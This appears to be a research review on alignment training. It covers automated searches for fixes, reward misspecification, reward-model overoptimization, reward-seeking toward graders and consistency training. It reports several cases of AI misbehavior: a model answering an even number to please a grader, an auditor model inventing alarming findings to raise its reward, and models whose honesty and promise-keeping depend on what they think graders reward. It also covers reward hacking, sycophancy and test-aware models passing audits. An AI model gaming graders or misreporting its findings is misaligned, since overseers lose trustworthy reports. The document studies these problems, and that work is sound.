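$$\frac{k}{10}\,\Big(\prod_{i\ \mathrm{improved}} c_i\Big)^{1/k}$$

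A method that closes 20 percent of the gap on all ten problems gets the same score as one that closes 40 percent on five and nothing on the other five. A separate rule rejected any method that made one of the ten problems significantly worse.

The best accepted method scored 21.6 percent on the 32-billion-weight model and 38.7 percent on the larger one. The average audit rating fell from 6.20 to 4.92 on the smaller model and from 6.54 to 4.30 on the larger. The method improved the measure the agents were optimizing, but Petri could no longer serve as an independent test.

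Refusals again limited what the agents could achieve. On the smaller model, one method scored 48.0 percent, more than twice the winner's result, but the team rejected it because the model refused too many harmless requests. Excessive refusal was a reason for 69 of that search's 73 rejections. The winner passed only because the uncertainty range for its refusal rating just reached the allowed limit. Its rating was 1.047, compared with 1.011 for the untreated model. When agents submit hundreds of models, some are likely to pass a noisy check by luck, and those that give up a little helpfulness for safety have an advantage in the ranking.

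### The Opus 4.8 experiment

The test closest to real use reversed the roles and had a weaker model improve a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had received some supervised alignment training but not most of Anthropic's usual process. To save time, Sonnet could choose only the training data, not the method. It tried more than 50 datasets in about 60 hours. The best, about 2,400 examples from simple templates and public sources, closed 65 percent of the safety gap in a Petri audit. The released Opus 4.8, with Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72 percent.

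This search was also run on the large model itself, so it is not evidence of transfer from small models. It does suggest that transfer is sometimes unnecessary, because developers can do many short fine-tuning runs even on a very large model. Searching on the large model would be less practical for faults that appear only when a model works on its own for days, because each attempt would need long test runs. Developers would then have a reason to search on a smaller model again.

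The models may also be less alike than the two percentages make them look. Sonnet 5 optimized for this particular audit, and its result is the best of more than 50 attempts. Anthropic says the winning recipe is roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production procedure, but that the ten faults are narrow compared with those that matter in production. They don't include political bias, for example.

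A frontier model may also recognize that it is being audited. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a more realistic test environment on top of Petri, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that models considered the possibility of a test much less often there than in Petri. Chen and colleagues rejected any dataset that made the model show more awareness of being tested. The judge could detect this awareness only from the conversation, so a model that recognized the test without mentioning it would have passed.

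The team also did not test whether any of the fixes last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. A developer who applies a fix early and then trains the model to write code or operate software would have to measure the alignment failure again afterwards.

### Alignment work without a score

All of these searches depended on faults that someone already knew how to measure. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (May 2026) had argued in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that much of alignment research lacks such measures, so automating it could produce convincing but false evidence of safety even if the agents sabotage nothing.

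Developers will eventually need to estimate how likely the next model is to be pursuing a hidden goal. Nobody can measure this directly, because it isn't safe to test a dangerous model where it could do serious harm. Researchers have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and judge what the results imply. Bowkis and colleagues call such work a hard-to-supervise fuzzy task, meaning that it has no clear criteria for success and that people judge it in systematically flawed ways.

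They expect people to miss more errors in AI research than in human research. Training agents on human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they don't. Agents also make unfamiliar mistakes, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test to the model taking it. Other sciences correct their errors over time, but here a developer might release a dangerous model before anyone finds the error.

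Evidence from several papers is also hard to combine. Suppose ten papers each double the odds that a model is safe. If the papers are independent and the odds start out even, the combined odds are 1,024 to 1. But if all ten rest on the same untested assumption, they may provide little more evidence than one paper, which would put the odds closer to 2 to 1. Agents with the same weights and training are especially likely to share assumptions.

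Chen and colleagues reply that they chose measurable faults for this reason. In the first version of their paper, they write that an "objective benchmark, not a fallible human" decides whether a fix works. In the revised version, they refer to evaluations specified in advance rather than open-ended human judgment. This is fairer, because people choose the benchmarks and language models grade some of them. They also state that their results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise.

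The reply answers the objection for the search, since an agent can't raise a benchmark score by arguing. But someone still has to judge how much safer a model is when it closes 82 percent of the gap on deception benchmarks and 28 percent in an audit, and that is the kind of judgment Bowkis and colleagues worry about. The tests also aren't fully independent of one another, because Claude models proposed the methods, checked the code, and ran and graded the audits.

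A small-scale search also needs a small model that has the fault. Some faults may first appear in the most capable models, or be too rare in weaker ones for anyone to have built a benchmark. For those, the agents would have neither a score to improve nor a small model to test fixes on.

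## What a fixed objective does as models become more capable

A training objective can have a flaw that does no harm until a model is capable enough to exploit it. Most tests of transfer cannot isolate this effect, because the data, the settings and the length of training change along with the model. Some researchers have instead kept the objective fixed and varied the model's capability or the starting model. In these experiments, some flawed objectives, but not all, did much more harm with stronger models.

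### Rewards that fail above a threshold

A misspecified reward differs from what its designers want, often because the real goal is hard to measure. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) wrote nine such rewards, called proxies, for four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, setting pandemic restrictions, dosing insulin and playing the Atari game Riverraid. They also defined a true reward for each task, but trained agents only on the proxies. They varied the number of weights in the agents by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the task.

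With five of the nine proxies, larger networks ended up with less true reward. In four of those cases, the true reward dropped suddenly above a certain network size, while the proxy reward jumped and the agents' behavior visibly changed. Pan and colleagues call this a phase transition.

In one traffic task, the agent controls cars that need to merge from a ramp onto a highway full of simulated human drivers. The designers want short commutes, but the proxy rewards a high average speed, which sounds similar. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the highway traffic slightly, while larger networks learned to stop on the ramp. This raised the average speed because the cars on the highway, which greatly outnumber those on the ramp, no longer had to make room, but it left the passengers on the ramp stuck.

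A made-up example shows how average speed can rise while the average commute gets longer. Suppose there are ten cars, one of them on the ramp, each with a kilometer to go. If the ramp car merges, all ten drive at 20 meters per second and arrive in 50 seconds. If it stops, the other nine drive at 25 meters per second and arrive in 40 seconds, while the ramp car waits for the full ten minutes of the simulation. The average speed rises from 20 to 22.5 meters per second, but the average commute also rises, from 50 seconds to 96.

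An automated search that compared reward functions on small networks could easily have chosen average speed, because small networks trained on it behaved well. Checking that the proxy and the true reward usually move together would not have helped much, since they were strongly correlated in most of the nine cases. At the larger size, someone who monitored only the speed would miss the failure, but anyone who looked at the ramp would see it immediately.

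How bad a drop in true reward is depends on what the designers included in that reward. One proxy reward for pandemic policy left out the political cost of restrictions. Larger networks trained on it imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. Their true reward fell because the designers had counted early restrictions as politically costly, but some people would prefer the larger networks' policy.

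With the other four proxies, larger networks did no worse. One Riverraid proxy rewarded the plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game score. Larger networks steered better and survived longer, which raised both the proxy and the true reward. But a few agents found a bug that stopped the plane at the start of the level, where nothing could hit it. With the second Riverraid proxy, larger networks caused no decline, but longer training eventually did. A proxy that still works after one kind of increase in capability may therefore fail after another.

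These agents were tiny compared with language models, and each learned a single task from scratch. The experiments show that thresholds exist, but not where a language model would reach one.

### Over-optimizing a reward model

For language models, the proxy is often a reward model trained on human preferences. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when a language model is trained too hard against one. Asking people to rate every stage of training would have cost too much, so they replaced the human raters with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion weights. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion weights on 90,000 of those pairs. Finally, they trained a language model against each proxy and tracked how the gold model scored its answers.

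The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. For reinforcement learning, the gold score fits

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$$

where KL measures how far the model has moved from its starting point. The coefficient $\alpha$ describes how much true reward the model gains at first, and $\beta$ how fast the proxy's errors eat into that gain. (This $\beta$ is not the strength of the KL penalty.) Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at

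$$d^{*} = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}, \qquad R(d^{*}) = \beta d^{*}$$

Gao and colleagues found that $\alpha$ was almost the same for reward models of all sizes, while $\beta$ shrank smoothly as the reward model grew. The table illustrates this with invented coefficients, using $\alpha = 0.3$ in both columns.

| KL from the starting model | True reward, $\beta = 0.10$ | True reward, $\beta = 0.08$ |
|---|---|---|
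| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| 55 | 0.74 | 1.04 |
| 245 | 0.39 | 1.25 |
| 400 | 0.01 | 1.21 |

Reducing $\beta$ by a fifth moves the peak from a KL of 55 to 245. If developers chose to stop at 245 with the better reward model and then did the same with the worse one, they would lose about half of the available gain. The two reward models look almost equally good early in training.

Gao and colleagues suspect that the fall in true reward comes mostly from answers unlike any the reward model learned from. For example, if longer answers were always better in its training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length far beyond the point where people stop wanting it. Random noise in the proxy can't explain the fall. Noise inflates the highest scores, so the true reward rises less than the proxy predicts, but under simple assumptions it still rises.

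One example is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" A small reward model scored the language model's answers, and the highest-scoring one was selected. With 10 answers to choose from, it picked "A sponge", which had a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. With 100, it picked a description of a tornado, which raised the proxy score to 0.90 but lowered the gold score to −0.34. With 30,000, it picked a pothole, which had a slightly higher gold score than the sponge. Results for single questions are noisy, and the decline in gold score is clear only on average.

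In these experiments, a KL penalty affected the gold score in the same way as stopping training earlier, so it did not solve the problem. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

### Larger policies did not over-optimize more

Gao and colleagues compared policies (the models in training) of 1.2 and 6 billion weights, trained against the same reward model, and saw no sign that the larger policy found the reward model's errors faster. The two policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL, and the gaps between their proxy and gold scores were nearly the same. The larger policy gained less from the training, but only because it started from a higher score. The team repeated the comparison with a much larger reward model and got similar results.

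Differences in setup may explain why this result seems to conflict with the traffic experiment. The traffic agents learned from scratch, so the size of the network limited which strategies they could learn. Both language models had already learned from a huge amount of text and from human demonstrations, and they were compared after moving equally far from their starting points. A larger model that starts with good answers and stays close to them may exploit the reward model little more than a smaller one does.

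Gao and colleagues acknowledge that two model sizes are too few to establish a trend. They add that neither model was capable enough to manipulate the reward model deliberately, and that the curves might not hold for models that are.

Methods without a separate reward model have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao's formula also fits DPO and related methods when GPT-4's judgments replace the gold score. In its experiments, smaller models relied more on simple features such as answer length.

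### How much optimization the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how the curves depend on the amount of preference data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives one by treating training as a selection problem. Suppose the quality of each possible answer is a random draw from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. The best of $n$ draws lies at most about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log n}$ above the average, and choosing the best of $n$ answers moves a model by a KL of roughly $\log n$. Moving a model by a KL of $K$ therefore improves quality by at most about $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$.

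But a developer can recognize a good answer only if the preference data contain information about it. A dataset of $M$ comparisons covers at most $2M$ answers, and only a fraction $p$ of them are relevant to any one prompt. Combining the two limits gives

$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

With 300,000 comparisons and $p = 0.001$, the second limit is 6.4, so the gain can't exceed 3.6 standard deviations. Ten times as much data raises the limit to 8.7 and the largest possible gain by 17 percent, to 4.2. Raising the limit by one unit of KL takes about 2.7 times as many comparisons.

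Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction with a 70-billion-weight gold model and proxy reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion weights. The rule explained between 97 and 99 percent of the variation in their results. They tested ways of selecting and reweighting answers rather than full reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues had found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL for the same gain, so the exact budgets won't carry over, but the slow growth with data probably matters there too. If developers keep increasing reinforcement learning and leave the reward model unchanged, they will eventually stop seeing gains and may lose the ones they had.

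### An audit score as a reward

Scores that language models assign have the same weakness. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to investigate other models for hidden misbehavior. Their first reward scored how concerning the audited model's behavior was. It came from Petri, the tool that had served as an independent test of the fixes for alignment failures. Their second reward depended on whether the auditor found a behavior the researchers had planted.

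Haiku learned to exploit both, either by making up alarming findings or by stating conclusions it had not established. A third reward worked better. A judge compared two investigations of the same model and rewarded the better one. Half of the training used models with nothing planted in them, so that raising false alarms did not increase the reward. The resulting auditor scored 72.7 for audit quality, compared with 68.0 for the larger Claude Opus 4.6, and almost never reported a problem where there was none.

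Petri's score may still be a good measure of models that have never trained on it. The experiment shows that a score can work as a test but fail as a training target. A search that selects methods by such a score puts some of the same optimization pressure on it.

### Siding with the grader

A model can also learn to optimize for the grader itself. In one test, a late version of an OpenAI model was asked for a random odd number, along with stray text indicating that a grader rewarded even ones. The model reasoned about the grader and answered 4.

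*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, Apollo Research and OpenAI, 2026) measures how common reward-seeking is, defining it as acting on beliefs about what the grader rewards. Reward-seeking is hard to detect in ordinary training because, as long as the grader rewards good work, a model trying to please the grader behaves the same as one trying to do the task well.

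The team therefore changed what the model believed. They fine-tuned one copy on invented articles, papers and textbook pages according to which graders reward one style of Python code and OpenAI's leadership prefers another. A second copy learned the reverse. If $f$ is the first style, $G$ the grader and $D$ the developer, the measure is

$$\text{grader gap} = \mathrm{rate}_f(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \mathrm{rate}_f(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

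If the first copy uses style $f$ in 70 percent of its programs and the second in 30 percent, the gap is 40 points in the grader's favor. The gap is zero if both copies have the same bias toward the style and use it 90 percent of the time. It is negative if they follow the developer instead of the grader.

Højmark and colleagues applied the test to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run that aimed only at capabilities and included no safety training. The grader gap tended to grow over the run. The gap stayed small when the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as users and the developer, so the model had become more sensitive to graders in particular rather than to authority in general.

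The same pattern appeared in tests of honesty. In one, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found it couldn't finish the task without it. Whether the late version kept its promise depended heavily on whether it believed graders reward honesty or finishing the task. The early version's behavior depended on this much less.

An alignment objective can fail without any change in its score. Suppose a training recipe rewards honest answers, and both an early and a late version of a model learn to give them. The late version may be honest only because it believes honesty earns reward, and it could stop being honest when it believes otherwise. Recent models also often suspect they are being tested, so a good score may reflect how they behave when they expect to be graded.

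Højmark and colleagues checked their measure on a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that other researchers had trained to exploit flawed rewards. Its grader gap on one coding style was 86 points, compared with 33 for the ordinary version. A second model with milder training of this kind changed much less.

The main result still comes from a single training run, and the measured trend is over training time, not model size. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the result by testing the open model Olmo 3 before and after reinforcement learning, but did not find the effect. Olmo's training may have been too short or too narrow to produce it, or the effect may depend on something particular to o3.

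### Variety in training environments

Varied environments made discovered learning rules such as DiscoRL more general, but the same variety might encourage reward-seeking in language models. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Apollo Research with coauthors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for a given amount of compute, greater variety favors strategies that work in many environments, such as trying to please the grader.

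An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, leads to a similar hypothesis that reward-seeking can become dominant even if it is very rare at the start, provided the training is varied enough. The rarer it is at the start, the more varied the training must be.

An example shows why. Suppose a habit that suits one environment starts with odds of 1 to 100, and reward-seeking starts with odds of 1 to 10,000. Each training update multiplies a strategy's odds by 1.1 if the strategy earns extra reward in the environment used for that update. After 100 updates in the environment that suits the habit, both strategies' odds have grown about 13,800-fold, to 138 to 1 for the habit but only 1.4 to 1 for reward-seeking.

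If the same 100 updates are spread evenly over ten environments, each with its own habit, each habit gets 10 updates, which raise its odds only to about 1 to 39. Reward-seeking works in all ten environments, so all 100 updates reinforce it and its odds again reach 1.4 to 1. It is now about fifty times more likely than any of the habits, although it started out a hundred times less likely.

The argument applies equally to good strategies. In a comment on *Physics of RL*, a reader points out that arithmetic also works across many environments and has nothing to do with seeking reward. Varied environments favor all general strategies, including real skills, and the toy model alone isn't enough to predict which one will dominate.

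This also explains how variety can help in one case and hurt in the other. Training in many environments removes a shortcut only if the shortcut fails in some of them. A learning rule that exploits a quirk of one Atari game does badly in the next. But a language model in reinforcement learning always has a grader, so guessing what the grader will reward can raise reward in every environment. Adding more environments of the same kind would not select against it. Developers would need environments where trying to please the grader leads to different behavior from doing the task well, and gets less reward. Such environments are hard to build, because the reward has to come from some grader.

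### The same objective on different starting models

The odds in the calculation are those of the model before reinforcement learning begins, so the same objective can have different results on two models. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes this as a rich-get-richer effect. Training can only reinforce behavior that the model produces. In a batch of 1,000 answers, a strategy with a probability of 1 in 100 appears about ten times, while one with a probability of 1 in 10,000 is absent from about nine batches out of ten. The common strategy therefore tends to be reinforced earlier, and each success makes it more common.

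*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) tested how much the starting model matters for consistency training, the approach behind the agents' best fix for deception. Consistency training teaches a model to agree with itself, so the model's existing behavior largely determines the result.

They first gave open models one of four faults on purpose: sycophancy, reward hacking, emergent misalignment, or a spurious correlation. In emergent misalignment, narrow training on something like risky financial advice makes a model behave badly in general. The spurious correlation was a habit of rating restaurant reviews as positive if they mention the ambiance. They then applied consistency training and measured the fault again.

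The table covers the five methods that train a model on its own answers, usually after some selection or revision. Changes are in percentage points, and a negative number means the fault became less common.

| Fault | 7–20 billion weights, runs that improved (%) | Average change | 70 billion weights, runs that improved (%) | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 58 | −9.1 | 0 | +23.0 |
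| Emergent misalignment | 61 | −1.8 | 100 | −22.2 |
| Spurious correlation | 46 | −0.3 | 90 | −25.5 |
| Sycophancy | 24 | +4.2 | 40 | +8.2 |

A team that tested only the smaller models would have expected reward hacking to decrease modestly, then seen it get much worse at larger scale. It would also have seen almost no effect on two other faults, and might have dropped methods that worked well at 70 billion parameters.

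The results at 70 billion weights are preliminary, with ten runs per fault on two closely related models and one random seed. The larger models were also trained for 20 passes over the data, compared with 3 to 10 for the smaller ones, so model size may not be the only cause. Africa and Mani suggest that larger models exploit rewards more coherently, which makes the behavior stable enough for consistency training to preserve.

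Stability may also explain why sycophancy got worse at both scales. Sycophantic answers followed a fixed pattern of agreement and praise, while reward hacking in the smaller models took many different forms. Selecting among several answers seems to have contributed too, since sycophancy hardly changed when the team trained smaller models on a single answer per prompt.

The effect of consistency training depended especially clearly on the starting model with the 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1. The training raised sycophancy by 19.8 points in the pretrained version, but lowered it by only 0.2 points in the version that had already had Meta's instruction and preference training.

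The deception fix more closely resembles two other methods in the study, which train a model to ignore misleading cues. Africa and Mani tested these only on models with up to 20 billion weights. The two methods lowered reward hacking by 48.5 and 55.2 points but raised sycophancy by 10.0 and 18.8. Earlier studies found that such training reduced sycophancy, but they started with normal models, whose answers to neutral questions were mostly sound, so the results don't conflict. The large drop in reward hacking is somewhat suspect, because models trained with these two methods scored 26 and 28 percent on the MMLU exam, where guessing earns 25, while the other methods left scores at about 52. Some of these models may have stopped exploiting rewards because they had become incapable of most tasks.

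As a side effect, compliance with harmful requests on a separate test rose in 489 of 494 runs, from almost zero to 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1. A developer who measured only the targeted fault would have missed this increase.

### Evidence that larger models generalize better

Several of these results were better for larger models. Large reward models were more robust, and consistency training reduced two faults much more at 70 billion parameters. Burns and colleagues' confidence term also helped large student models most.

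A plausible reason is that a more capable model better understands what its developers mean. If developers reward a small model for honest answers about medicine, it may learn only some phrases that are common in those answers. A larger model already has a concept of honesty that covers many other situations, and strengthening that concept may be the easiest way to earn the reward. But the larger model also has a better concept of a grader, so it may learn to satisfy the grader instead.

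OpenAI researchers found that desirable traits can spread in this way. They used reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios to reward traits such as truthfulness and willingness to accept correction, and the model improved on several alignment benchmarks. Samyani and Jozdien (2026) repeated the experiment in *Beneficial Trait RL*, using open models and their own training data. On gpt-oss-20b, 100 training steps were enough to improve the traits in subject areas the training had not covered. The model also did better on alignment benchmarks and was harder to prompt into a harmful persona.

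The effect was much weaker on two other models. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that the training data were not good enough for those models, and that newer models had less room to improve. If so, the same data and reward become less useful as the starting model gets better, which would be a lost benefit rather than a danger. The experiment does not test whether size helps, because the models also differed in many other ways.

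It does suggest a more hopeful reading of the calculation about variety. If honesty earns reward in every environment, every update strengthens it, just as every update strengthens reward-seeking. Telling the two apart would take a test like the one Højmark and colleagues ran on o3.
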